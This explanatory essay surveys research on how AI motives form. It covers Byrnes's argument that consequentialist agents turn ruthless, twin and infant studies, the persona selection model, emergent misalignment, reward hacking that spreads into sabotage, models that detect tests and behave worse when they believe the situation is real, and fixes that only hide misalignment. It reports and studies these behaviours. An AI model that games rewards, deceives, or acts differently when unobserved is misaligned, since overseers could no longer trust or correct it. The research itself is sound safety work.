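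An AI that could run an innovative company for years would need some way to find actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic ways. One is consequentialism, by which he means that the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about. The other is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it.

Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are consequentialist in that they search for whatever scores highest. Byrnes argues that this turns mild aims into extreme ones. An agent that starts with "It's good if the human is happy" would try to make that happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcing drugs on the human. As evidence, he cites the experience of researchers who built such programs before language models became dominant and found that the programs exploited loopholes in their scoring rules. Turner's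 point that trained agents need not pursue reward applies less to this argument, because Byrnes has in mind agents that plan as well as learn.

Byrnes does not think kind humans are counter-evidence, because although people are consequentialist learners too, evolution gave them social drives. An AI of this type would have such drives only if programmers wrote them into its reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. Polite language models do not reassure him either. He argues that they get nearly all their abilities from imitating human writing, and the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless.

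He expects that protection to disappear. He thinks language models that keep relying on imitation will never get far beyond what people already know, and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence instead. If developers do find a way to make language models superintelligent, he thinks it will be by giving them the full power of consequentialism, which will also make them ruthless.

The loophole-finding is well documented and is good evidence that a consequentialist agent will not respect its designers' intentions just because the designers had them. The argument about language models is more disputable. One reader objected that developers are training these models with more and more reinforcement learning, so evidence that their abilities come from imitation may soon be out of date. A model trained this way might also keep human-like goals as it gets better at planning, because it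 started from human writing.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. For science to advance inside the box, there must be some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks errors would pile up unless the choice depended on consequences. Over time, choosing ideas by their consequences would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

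The reader replied that people in the box would also choose ideas by their consequences, but that their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might do the same. Byrnes thinks language models can imitate someone who has spent a month learning a branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning itself in a way that carries over to new subjects. Whether they can is an empirical question that the thought experiment does not settle.

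### Culture, punishment and power

Byrnes may also overestimate how much of human morality comes from inborn drives. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that people learn much of what they value from culture, which extends their social instincts through reasoning. The reader wrote that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among those who saw slaves suffer every day, though the slaves themselves presumably objected. Hardly anyone before the 18th century had a utilitarian concern for everybody's suffering, yet some people now feel it strongly. If ideas can turn into feelings in this way, an AI might acquire good values from human culture without having human drives.

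Byrnes replied that people absorb culture, particularly from people of high status, because their drives make them want to. He thinks every movement draws on something people already find motivating. Charity draws on compassion, and xenophobia has inborn roots too, but no movement campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves, because people have no existing motivation to care about it.

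Both views could be right, since inborn drives may limit which causes can move people while culture determines which ones do. But moral change is hard to explain by drives alone. Human genes changed very little between the time when slavery was widely accepted and its abolition in most countries.

Another reader doubted that social drives keep most people well behaved. The reader argued that people depend on one another for a living, and that those who go too far usually get caught. States and companies that nobody could punish often behaved appallingly, as in the colonisation of Africa. Byrnes largely agreed. He uses human kindness to show that a learner driven by rewards can be kind, and he does not claim that most people would stay kind with unlimited power.

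The same worry came up in response to *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), which proposed building refined versions of the brain's prosocial computations into AI. The essay acknowledged that some of these computations may also do harm, since a machine able to love its neighbour might also hate the neighbour's killer. It offered as reassurance that people can notice and criticise such flaws. But one reader asked whether human kindness is stable only because people live among others of roughly equal power.

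Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether social motives can survive great differences in power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught, and a superintelligence could make sure it was never caught. But he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing if he is sure he is right. He takes this to mean that pride in being honest matters more to him than fear of disapproval. He concludes that such motives can survive, but only under the right conditions. One man's introspection is weak evidence for that, especially since he has never had such power.

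### What twins can show

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used evidence from genetics to criticise shard theory. He pointed out that genetic differences account for a considerable part of the differences between adults' values, while the family they grew up in accounts for much less. He thought shard theory came too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. Pope and Turner's side replied that the theory concerns how genes influence values and does not predict how strong that influence is. They guessed roughly that genes explain about 50% of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

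Figures like these mostly come from comparing twins. Identical twins share virtually all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If r_I is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and r_F is the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are:

- heritability = 2(r_I − r_F)
- effect of the shared family environment = 2r_F − r_I

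Correlations of 0.64 and 0.335, for example, give a heritability of 61% and a family effect of 3%. The remaining 36% comes from experiences that twins do not share and from measurement error.

Knafo and Plomin reported those percentages in 2006 for parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour in seven-year-olds, from a study of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. For age two, they estimated heritability at 32% and the family effect at 47%. In 2005, Viding and colleagues studied teachers' ratings of callousness in about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins. They estimated that genes accounted for 67% of the gap between very callous children and the average child, and found no effect of the shared family environment. Antisocial behaviour was also more heritable in callous children (81%) than in other antisocial children (30%).

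The heritability estimates for kindness and callousness are similar, so they are no reason to think that either is more inborn. Even a careful comparison could not show that, because heritability measures how much of the variation between people in one population is explained by genetic differences. Nearly everyone has two legs because of their genes, but most differences in the number of legs come from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is low. If every baby had equally strong sympathy reward, the heritability of sympathy reward would be zero, even though it would be completely inborn.

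A heritable value can also be learned. A child who is calm by temperament may get more smiles from adults, and those smiles may teach her to enjoy their company. A twin study would count that enjoyment as genetic. High heritability is therefore equally consistent with shard theory, in which genes influence what a child finds rewarding, and with Byrnes's social drives. Byrnes thinks that differences in the strength of inborn drives explain much of human personality, but twin correlations cannot confirm that mechanism.

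Upbringing can matter for a heritable trait too. Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adoptive families and found that toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, even though the mothers had little or no contact with them. But the link was weaker when adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged the children.

Heritability also does not limit how far a whole society can change. If schools made every child kinder by the same amount, the differences between children would remain, and so would the heritability. Height is about 80% heritable in rich countries, yet the average height of European men rose by about 11 centimetres between the 1870s and 1980. A heritability of 61% for prosocial behaviour is compatible with large cultural gains or losses in kindness.

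### Babies and helpers

Studies of very young babies show more directly what is inborn, because babies have had less time to learn. Some evidence supports the first step in Byrnes's account, the crude detectors. Johnson and colleagues reported in 1991 that babies less than an hour old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. This shows an inborn interest in faces, but it doesn't show that babies care how other people feel.

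In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom seemed to find something much closer to a moral sense. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes repeatedly fail to climb a hill. One character helped by pushing it up, and another pushed it down. When the researchers then offered the babies both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

Other laboratories had mixed results. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues suggested that the babies had merely liked seeing the climber bounce at the top. ManyBabies, an international network of infant researchers, later ran a much larger replication in 37 laboratories. The team tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the data from 567. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. Among babies who saw the characters push an object with no eyes, 55.9% chose the one that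 pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance.

The replication is far better evidence than the original study of 28 babies, and it makes a strong preference for helpers at this age unlikely, at least in the hill experiment. It is less of a problem for Byrnes's theory, which requires babies to react to how people around them feel. A baby could do that without being able to judge what one wooden shape does to another.

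In a 2006 experiment, Warneken and Tomasello had an adult stage small problems, such as dropping something and being unable to reach it, in front of 24 children aged 18 months. The adult offered no reward, but 22 of the children helped at least once. By that age, though, children have had a year and a half of smiles and thanks from adults, so the experiment cannot show whether their wish to help is inborn or learned from those rewards.

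## How language models acquire motives from text and training

Before developers reward a language model for anything, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text by and about people, who have inborn social drives like those Byrnes describes. The model has no such drives itself. One account of its motives starts with the characters in that text.

### A repertoire of characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting how a story continues requires keeping track of what each character wants. In one of their examples, a model completes a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. A network that learns to continue millions of stories, speeches and forum arguments can imitate many characters, which Marks and colleagues call personas.

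Developers then train the network on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, strengthening the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that this mostly selects and refines an existing character rather than creating a new agent with new goals. That would explain why AI assistants sometimes write about "our ancestors" or describe themselves as laughing, which developers had no obvious reason to reward. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter version of their account for the public, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't humanlike.

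In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei disputes a well-known argument that AI will inevitably seek power because a model trained to achieve many different goals will learn that power helps with nearly all of them. He objects that this assumes a model pursues one narrow goal. In his view, models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and later training selects one or more personas from that range. He is not entirely reassured by this, because a model could take on the personality of a power-hungry character from fiction without working out that power is useful.

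Models can imitate unpleasant characters. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a Claude model's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Runaway AIs in stories and thought experiments are often obsessed with paperclips, and it is hard to see how Anthropic's training could have rewarded an interest in them.

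In shard theory, rewards build motives, whereas in the persona account, the model has already learned motives from text and reward mainly selects among them. The persona account also predicts that training that changes one trait should change others that tend to accompany it in people, because a character's traits are linked. Shard theory does not obviously predict this.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

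Betley and colleagues (2025; later version in *Nature*, January 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short further round of training, called fine-tuning, using only examples of insecure code. The model then misbehaved in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

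*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give each answer in the training data. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, but a teacher who writes a flawed program for a class is not. The explanation also covers cases without malice. After one model learned to use archaic bird names, it said that the United States has 38 states, which was true for part of the 19th century.

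The simplest mathematical version of this idea treats each training example as evidence about the character. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of malice = old odds × (chance that a malicious character gives this answer ÷ chance that a helpful one does)

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Chance of malice before | Training example | Chance a helpful character does this | Chance a malicious character does this | Chance of malice after |
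|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Insecure code that nobody asked for | 1% | 50% | 34% |
| 1% | Secure code | 99% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1% | Insecure code that the user asked for | 95% | 95% | 1% |
| 90% | Refusal to help harass someone | 50% | 1% | 15% |

When the model starts out helpful, the bad example adds 33 percentage points and the good one removes only half a point. A helpful model is already likely to write secure code, so an example of it provides little evidence. The rule itself doesn't favour malice. In the last row, a good example has the larger effect because the model was unlikely to produce it.

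The third row corresponds to the security course. In inoculation prompting, developers can use the same effect deliberately by adding, during training, an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Real training makes many small adjustments, so a couple of examples would not change a model as quickly as the table suggests. Marks and colleagues also think treating training purely as evidence goes somewhat too far. Researchers have found a few internal features in trained assistants that were absent after pretraining, so the later training must have taught the network something new.

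### How large the changes are

Domingues and colleagues measured the effect in eight open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They fine-tuned each one on thirteen narrow datasets, including wrong medical answers and bad career advice, then asked 3,202 questions designed to reveal eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and abuse. They left out questions on the subject of the training. Their score is the fraction of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up:

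shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% after, the shift is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with a mean of about 0.23 across all eight models. The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4-31B, shifted least. Developers may have made newer models more robust, but the training method may also have left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched, and Gemma still shifted by 0.425 on deception. Ministral's results on tests of ability fell by nearly seven percentage points, so some of the bad answers counted in its shift may have been ordinary mistakes.

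Training on insecure code, the original method, had surprisingly little effect on these models. Afterward, their average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used was 0.00, although the wider test found a shift of 0.18 on discrimination. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers. Still, the results suggest that training on a bad dataset does not always make a model misaligned.

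The results are also evidence against the idea that bad traits come as a single package. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models that match on those questions can therefore still differ in how they misbehave, such as whether they mostly deceive or mostly discriminate.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives another reason to think that the traits are partly separate. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two methods to push the network's internal activity towards honesty. Its honesty score rose to 79.4% with one and 74.6% with the other, both well above the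 original score. But 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned, so something other than dishonesty must have caused many of them.

### Finding a character inside the network

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the network before the fine-tuning starts. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed one way to look, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises. They gave a model instructions to be evil, gave it instructions to be kind, and compared its internal activity:

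persona vector = average activity under the evil instructions − average activity under the kind ones

Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Their method resembles the one that produced the cheese vector in the maze experiment. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors to the network's activity produces the matching behaviour. Training data can strengthen or weaken the same vectors, as can instructions and examples in a conversation. Training therefore looks like a lasting instruction to play a certain character.

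*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, searched GPT-4o for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The one they named "toxic persona" had the largest effect on misaligned behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. This feature is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text.

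A stricter test is to remove the character and see whether the misalignment still appears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes this experiment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers found that, before any fine-tuning, four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions in the network's internal activity. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When the researchers removed the shared directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. When they added the directions to the original model without fine-tuning, the rate rose as high as 45.4%.

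These interventions show causation, not just correlation, at least in this model. Two other results also fit the persona account. Spreading the same number of bad examples over more subjects increased the broad misalignment, as expected if the examples are all evidence of the same bad character. Editing the network's weights after fine-tuning did not remove the disposition, so a bad character is apparently easier to prevent than to remove this way.

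*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* questions whether such explanations hold more widely, arguing that they depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations and on particular training datasets. For instance, the researcher chooses what an "evil" instruction includes, so a vector built from it may combine cruelty, rudeness and a theatrical writing style. The removal experiment shows that the removed directions matter for misalignment, but it does not identify exactly which traits they represent, and it covers only one model.

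### Learning from cheating and from stories

No developer would deliberately teach a model to write insecure code or give bad advice. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic case, in which a model learns to exploit loopholes during the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use. In Amodei's account of the experiment, researchers told a Claude model not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible and rewarded. The model learned to cheat and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei interprets this as Claude deciding it must be a "bad person" and acting accordingly.

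Anthropic solved this by changing the instruction to "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explaining that this would help the developers understand their training environments. The model still earned reward for the same kind of cheating, but the cheating no longer led to the other destructive behaviour. The model generalised differently depending on whether the cheating was disobedient.

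This is a problem for any theory in which the reward and the rewarded act alone determine the motive. Shard theory might be able to account for it, since the instruction is part of the situation and could change which computations get credit. But the theory would still need to explain why credit for breaking a rule about programming tests should strengthen sabotage. The persona account offers an explanation, which is that people who cheat after being told not to are more likely than others to do further harm.

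If models learn characters from text, writing about AI could shape how an AI behaves. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, tested whether the same thing happens with good and bad conduct by comparing four models pretrained on different text. Marks and colleagues report that extra descriptions of badly behaved AI made the assistant behave worse, and extra descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. The effect remained after the models were trained as assistants.

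The model trained on more text about well-behaved AI started out better aligned, but this did not protect it from later fine-tuning on bad advice. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Any one of these datasets made each model broadly misaligned, and the models' worst answers were about equally extreme.

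### Whether good lessons spread as far

In the experiment by Domingues and colleagues, bad lessons seem to spread much further than good ones. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. Bad answers shifted behaviour by about 0.23 on average, as described above, while good answers barely changed it.

Limited room to improve can explain at most part of this result, because the models behaved deceptively in 46 to 70% of cases on the deception test before any fine-tuning. A more likely explanation, given in the table's second row, is that models that already give correct medical advice learn almost nothing about their character from giving more of it. A correct answer is also little evidence of kindness, since an indifferent expert would give the same one.

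Training a model on examples of good behavior has a large effect when they contradict what the model normally does. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but had not learned to refuse anything. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and half were good responses to one kind of harmful request, either for help with harassment or for help with something illegal.

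Even the least effective of these narrow lessons cut the rate of unsafe answers by about 56 percentage points across a broad range of harmful requests. The models also improved on types of request that Del Pinal and colleagues had removed from the training examples. For instance, training a model to respond well to requests for help with illegal activity made it less likely to produce misinformation.

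A second test makes it less likely that the models simply learned to refuse more often, a general habit that would not be evidence of concern for anyone. The researchers had written the good responses under four different sets of principles, three of them based on major ethical theories. They then asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models that had learned from responses based on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, agreed more with utilitarian statements, while those that had learned from duty-based responses agreed more with statements about following moral rules. The pattern was weaker for the fourth set, under which the model should defer to humans. A general habit of refusing would not produce these differences. However, the test measures only agreement with statements, so it does not show which theory a model would act on.

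Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned model on a small number of correct answers suppressed its emergent misalignment, even when those answers were about a different subject from the harmful training. Earlier training in refusal made little difference to how far misalignment spread. When they ran the harmful training on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as broadly misaligned as the version with safety training. Before the harmful training, 7% of its answers were misaligned, all in a few narrow areas.

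Narrow good training can spread widely, but these experiments cannot show whether it spreads as widely as bad training does. Domingues and colleagues used matched questions, but their models already gave mostly good answers. Del Pinal and colleagues started with a badly behaved model and report no equivalent harmful training. A fair test, which none of these experiments ran, would start with a model that behaves well about half the time, then teach one copy good lessons and another equally surprising bad lessons on the same narrow subject. It would then measure how each copy's behavior changed on other subjects, counting helpful acts as well as refusals.

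A model's final behaviour also depends heavily on what it is trained on and in what order, not only on the rate of spread, because training can move it in either direction with relatively few examples. Amodei hopes to influence this through Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. He compares the process to a child forming an identity by imitating the virtues of fictional role models. The experiments make it plausible that such a document changes behaviour broadly, but they give less reason to expect the good character to withstand later training that rewards something else.

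### Role-play or motive

Perhaps a misaligned model is only continuing a villain's script and has no bad motives. When it says it wants to rule the world, it may be producing a line that usually follows the text it has seen. Marks and colleagues suggest that wrong medical answers could make a model more sarcastic as well as more malicious, and a sarcastic reply might look much like a dangerous one.

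Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) argue that researchers over-interpret such behaviour because their concepts are ambiguous, their datasets are fragile and they run too few experiments on causes. Domingues and colleagues report that many studies use about fifty questions or fewer, some fewer than ten, and that the reported rate can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers.

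The intervention experiments address part of this criticism. Removing a set of internal directions during training eliminated the misaligned answers, which should not happen if they came only from the wording of a few questions. The drop in honesty on a separate test is also hard to explain by a few odd questions. But neither result rules out role-play, because a network that plays a villain presumably needs some internal representation of the villain.

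Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences affect text other than the Assistant's own lines. They wrote a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and ended it just before the result. Heads meant a simple problem about dice, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, it tended to favour the result that led to its preferred task, while the same model before assistant training usually gave both results about equal probability.

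The Assistant did not speak in this text, but its preferences still influenced the outcome. This is some evidence that training did more than teach the model what to make one character say. Marks and colleagues do not consider it conclusive, because the character's traits may simply affect everything the model writes.

There are several views about what lies behind the Assistant, the character a language model is trained to play. On one view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and might stop. On another, the network runs characters much as an operating system runs programs, and any goals belong to the characters. A third, intermediate view is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a network can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about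 the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to imitate Alice pretending not to know, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched, neither character would lie, because Bob doesn't know and Alice never answers, but the system as a whole would still deceive its users.

The difference between acting out a motive and having it may matter less than it seems in explaining how values form, because a value is any lasting influence on choice. A network that reliably plays a saboteur and has access to real tools will do real damage, whether or not anything in it wants to. It matters more how far the influence extends and whether it lasts when the situation changes.

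Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that Anthropic was testing it. When researchers altered another model's internal state so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. Domingues and colleagues cite a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that some remedies for emergent misalignment only hide it, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a particular context triggers it. These results seem to fit shard theory, in which the influences on behaviour depend on the situation, better than the idea of one character with settled motives. The persona account can explain them by supposing that different contexts bring out different characters, but each added character makes the account less predictive.

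The account may also become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. Reward can produce goal-directed behaviour by itself, since programs that learned chess and Go from scratch became superhuman without any human characters to imitate. A reader of *the persona selection model* pointed to *AI 2027*, a forecast in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort a model's existing character instead of selecting another. Byrnes goes further and expects enough learning from consequences to make a model ruthless.

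Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that their account had not seemed to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though developers had greatly expanded this kind of training. They did not measure this. They suggest that the account is most likely to fail if developers train models for work that no human character could do, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once.

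## The case that good drives accumulate

The learning rules that form motives do not favour kind ones, and inborn social drives seem to make people crueller to enemies as well as kinder to friends. If prosocial drives accumulate over time, something else must give them an advantage. Amodei thinks argument does, because people who agree on a small moral point can usually agree on a slightly larger one.

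### Small agreements that add up

Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*. A man from a society with values much like Amodei's own visits a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through a complicated battle game. The way people play tends to reflect their politics, and the visitor beats the emperor. Amodei thinks the visitor's values would win in reality too, because they are the sum of countless small decisions whose moral force is clear to nearly everyone. He gives three examples:

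- It is easy to agree that children shouldn't die of diseases we can prevent, then that this applies equally to everyone's children, and then that people should work together to prevent those deaths.
- Few people object to punishing someone who hurts others unnecessarily, and from there it is a short step to punishing everyone by the same rules.
- Most people think they should have control over their own lives and take responsibility for them.

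He argues that these intuitions, taken far enough, lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values. He claims only that there is a statistical tendency in this direction, not that the outcome is inevitable.

Values can be cumulative in this sense without compounding. Suppose a society adopts one fair norm and one cruel norm every decade. People keep all the fair norms, but each decade they talk one another out of a fifth of the cruel ones they already have. After 500 years, the society has 50 fair norms and about 5 cruel ones, even though having more norms of either kind never sped up the adoption of new ones. For fairness to compound, each fair norm people accept would have to make further ones easier to establish. The example about children suggests this could happen, since someone arguing for the third step can take the first two for granted. But some people reject even easy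 steps. If 90% of those who accept one step go on to accept the next, only 53% are left after six steps.

Harmful conclusions can also follow from a series of easy steps. A father who wants to protect his children may agree that the whole village needs protection, then that the next village is dangerous, and then that attacking first is safest. The example about punishment depends heavily on the word "unnecessarily", because people who start wars usually claim that they had to.

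Amodei's better reason to expect an asymmetry is that fairness tends to put people on the same side. Suppose ten people vote on how to divide 100 coins. If seven of them each want all the coins, they will back seven different proposals. The other three want equal shares, so they back the same proposal, and it gets the most votes.

But six of the ten could agree to take everything and leave the other four with nothing. Each of the six would get almost 17 coins instead of 10, and they would need to be fair only to one another. The four could break up this alliance by offering two of its members 20 coins each, which would leave 15 for each of the four. That is harder if the six share a language or religion that the others lack, since nobody can easily switch sides. The asymmetry is therefore fairly convincing when applied to lone bullies but much weaker when applied to groups that dominate other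 groups.

An argument can also change what people say is right without giving them much desire to act on it. For example, people may agree that distant children matter but give little to save them.

In Amodei's plan, too, good arguments win only if the people who accept them have enough power. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", partly because AI could give autocrats much better propaganda and surveillance. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI and share its benefits with countries that support them. He also hopes that uncensored information will weaken dictators, but that requires stopping them from censoring it.

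### Patience and influence

Christiano's argument would work even if nobody ever persuaded anyone, because it concerns who gains influence. It responds to the common fear that competition will gradually strip away empathy and leave only self-interest and skilful manipulation. He thinks this fear misunderstands what selection rewards. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first will not start by making people happy while the second expands unchecked. She will gather resources too, or join with others to stop him, and pursue happiness later with the share she has kept. (This is close to the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy that wins power for others.)

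The full argument needs four premises:

1. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they eventually want to do with them.
2. People, organisations or machines will become able to plan that far ahead and to create successors that share their values.
3. Those who care most about the distant future will then gain influence at the expense of everyone else.
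4. What people want for the distant future is mostly altruistic.

History does not look much like this. Christiano thinks this is because animals, including humans, mostly pursue goals that are close in time and space. Selection therefore favoured animals whose short-sighted drives happened to make them multiply and acquire resources. Parents also can't copy their values into their children. A charitable foundation has a similar problem, because its values drift back towards those of the people it can hire. He thinks machine intelligence could change this by letting each generation directly control what the next one values.

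He gives examples of the third premise from finance, family life and politics. Patient investors earn higher returns and eventually hold much of the wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Someone who cares what the government will be like in 100 years will use their political influence to shape that future government instead of trying to win today's disputes.

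A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be and how much it depends on the second premise. Patient people start with 1% of all wealth. Everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, but patient people reinvest four fifths of those earnings and others only one fifth, so patient people's wealth grows by 4% a year and everyone else's by 1%. Every 25 years, all wealth passes to heirs. Some heirs of patient people are impatient, and so are all heirs of impatient people.

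| Years | Patient share if all their wealth goes to patient heirs | If 80% does | If 40% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 16% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 78% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 98% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 61% | 0.02% |

When values pass on perfectly, patience compounds in the strict sense, since the odds grow by about 3% a year. With 80% inheritance, the patient share levels off at about 61%. If less than about 48% of the wealth goes to patient heirs, the patient share shrinks however well patient people invest. The result therefore depends at least as much on how well people pass on their values as on how patient they are.

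The fourth premise matters because a patient person may not be kind. Christiano observes that people tend to reach judgments about the far future that others would praise, even when nobody will hold them accountable. He adds that people usually prefer values they have thought through to hasty ones. Even those who care most about their own family or nation rarely want it to have a large share of civilisation's resources, and concern for others tends to widen once people have met their basic needs. He admits that he draws mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

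These observations are plausible, but they are weak evidence about what people would do with real power over the future. People can wish everyone well in the year 3000 without giving anything up, but someone who controls a large fortune might discover that he wants his descendants to rule.

If someone who wants to dominate others saves as patiently as an altruist, his wealth grows as fast, so altruists gain no ground on him. The argument therefore gives altruism an advantage over short-sighted harm, such as bullying for fun, but none over patient domination. Fanatics who would save everything for a single goal are the extreme case. Patient altruists' wealth may even grow more slowly, because they will be tempted to spend some of it on people who need help now.

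Christiano thinks that altruistic preferences create so much more value than selfish ones that they would account for most of the good in the future even with 1% of the resources. This follows from his own ethics, which he describes as roughly adding up the welfare of everyone who exists, and it isn't evidence for or against altruism growing over time.

A reader questioned whether people would build machines with stable, altruistic values soon enough, and whether those machines could survive against competitors. Christiano conceded that he had not addressed how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the probability that people would handle it above 50% but below 90%. He also thought a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else.

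That exception is important because a less patient rival has a long time in which to win irreversibly. In the table, even with perfect inheritance, patient people need about 157 years to go from 1% of the wealth to half. The reader added that the machines with stable values that people can build in time may be too inefficient to compete at all.

### Growth by sharing luck

Christiano's argument requires only that altruists keep up with their rivals. Cooperation might also help groups grow faster. Amodei touches on this idea when he mentions a well-known post by Scott Alexander about competition defeating itself. He does not name the post, but his description fits Alexander's fable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015).

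In the fable, a goddess orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. A rival goddess shows them a more beautiful life, but they reply that they cannot disobey the first. She therefore makes cooperation the best way to multiply. Cells that join into bodies soon outnumber those that stay behind in the swamp. Animals then form packs, and people form villages and trading civilisations. The first goddess fights back with tumours, freeloaders and war, but cooperation survives each time.

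The creatures in the fable already long for the better life and change only when it helps them multiply, so the fable does not really support the claim that fairness wins by argument. Strong tribes also enslave and absorb weaker ones, which makes the fable less comforting than Amodei's summary. Alexander has also pictured competition in other ways. Beren Millidge, in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop (December 2025), asked how human values might survive among many competing AIs and called this scenario "Moloch", Alexander's name for it.

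A mathematical argument supports the fable's first step, from single cells to bodies. In *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, Peters and Adamou (2015) asked why two cells would share food before either had a specialised job. They argue that sharing evens out luck, and that this alone makes the cells grow faster over time. A journal version appeared in 2022 as *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*.

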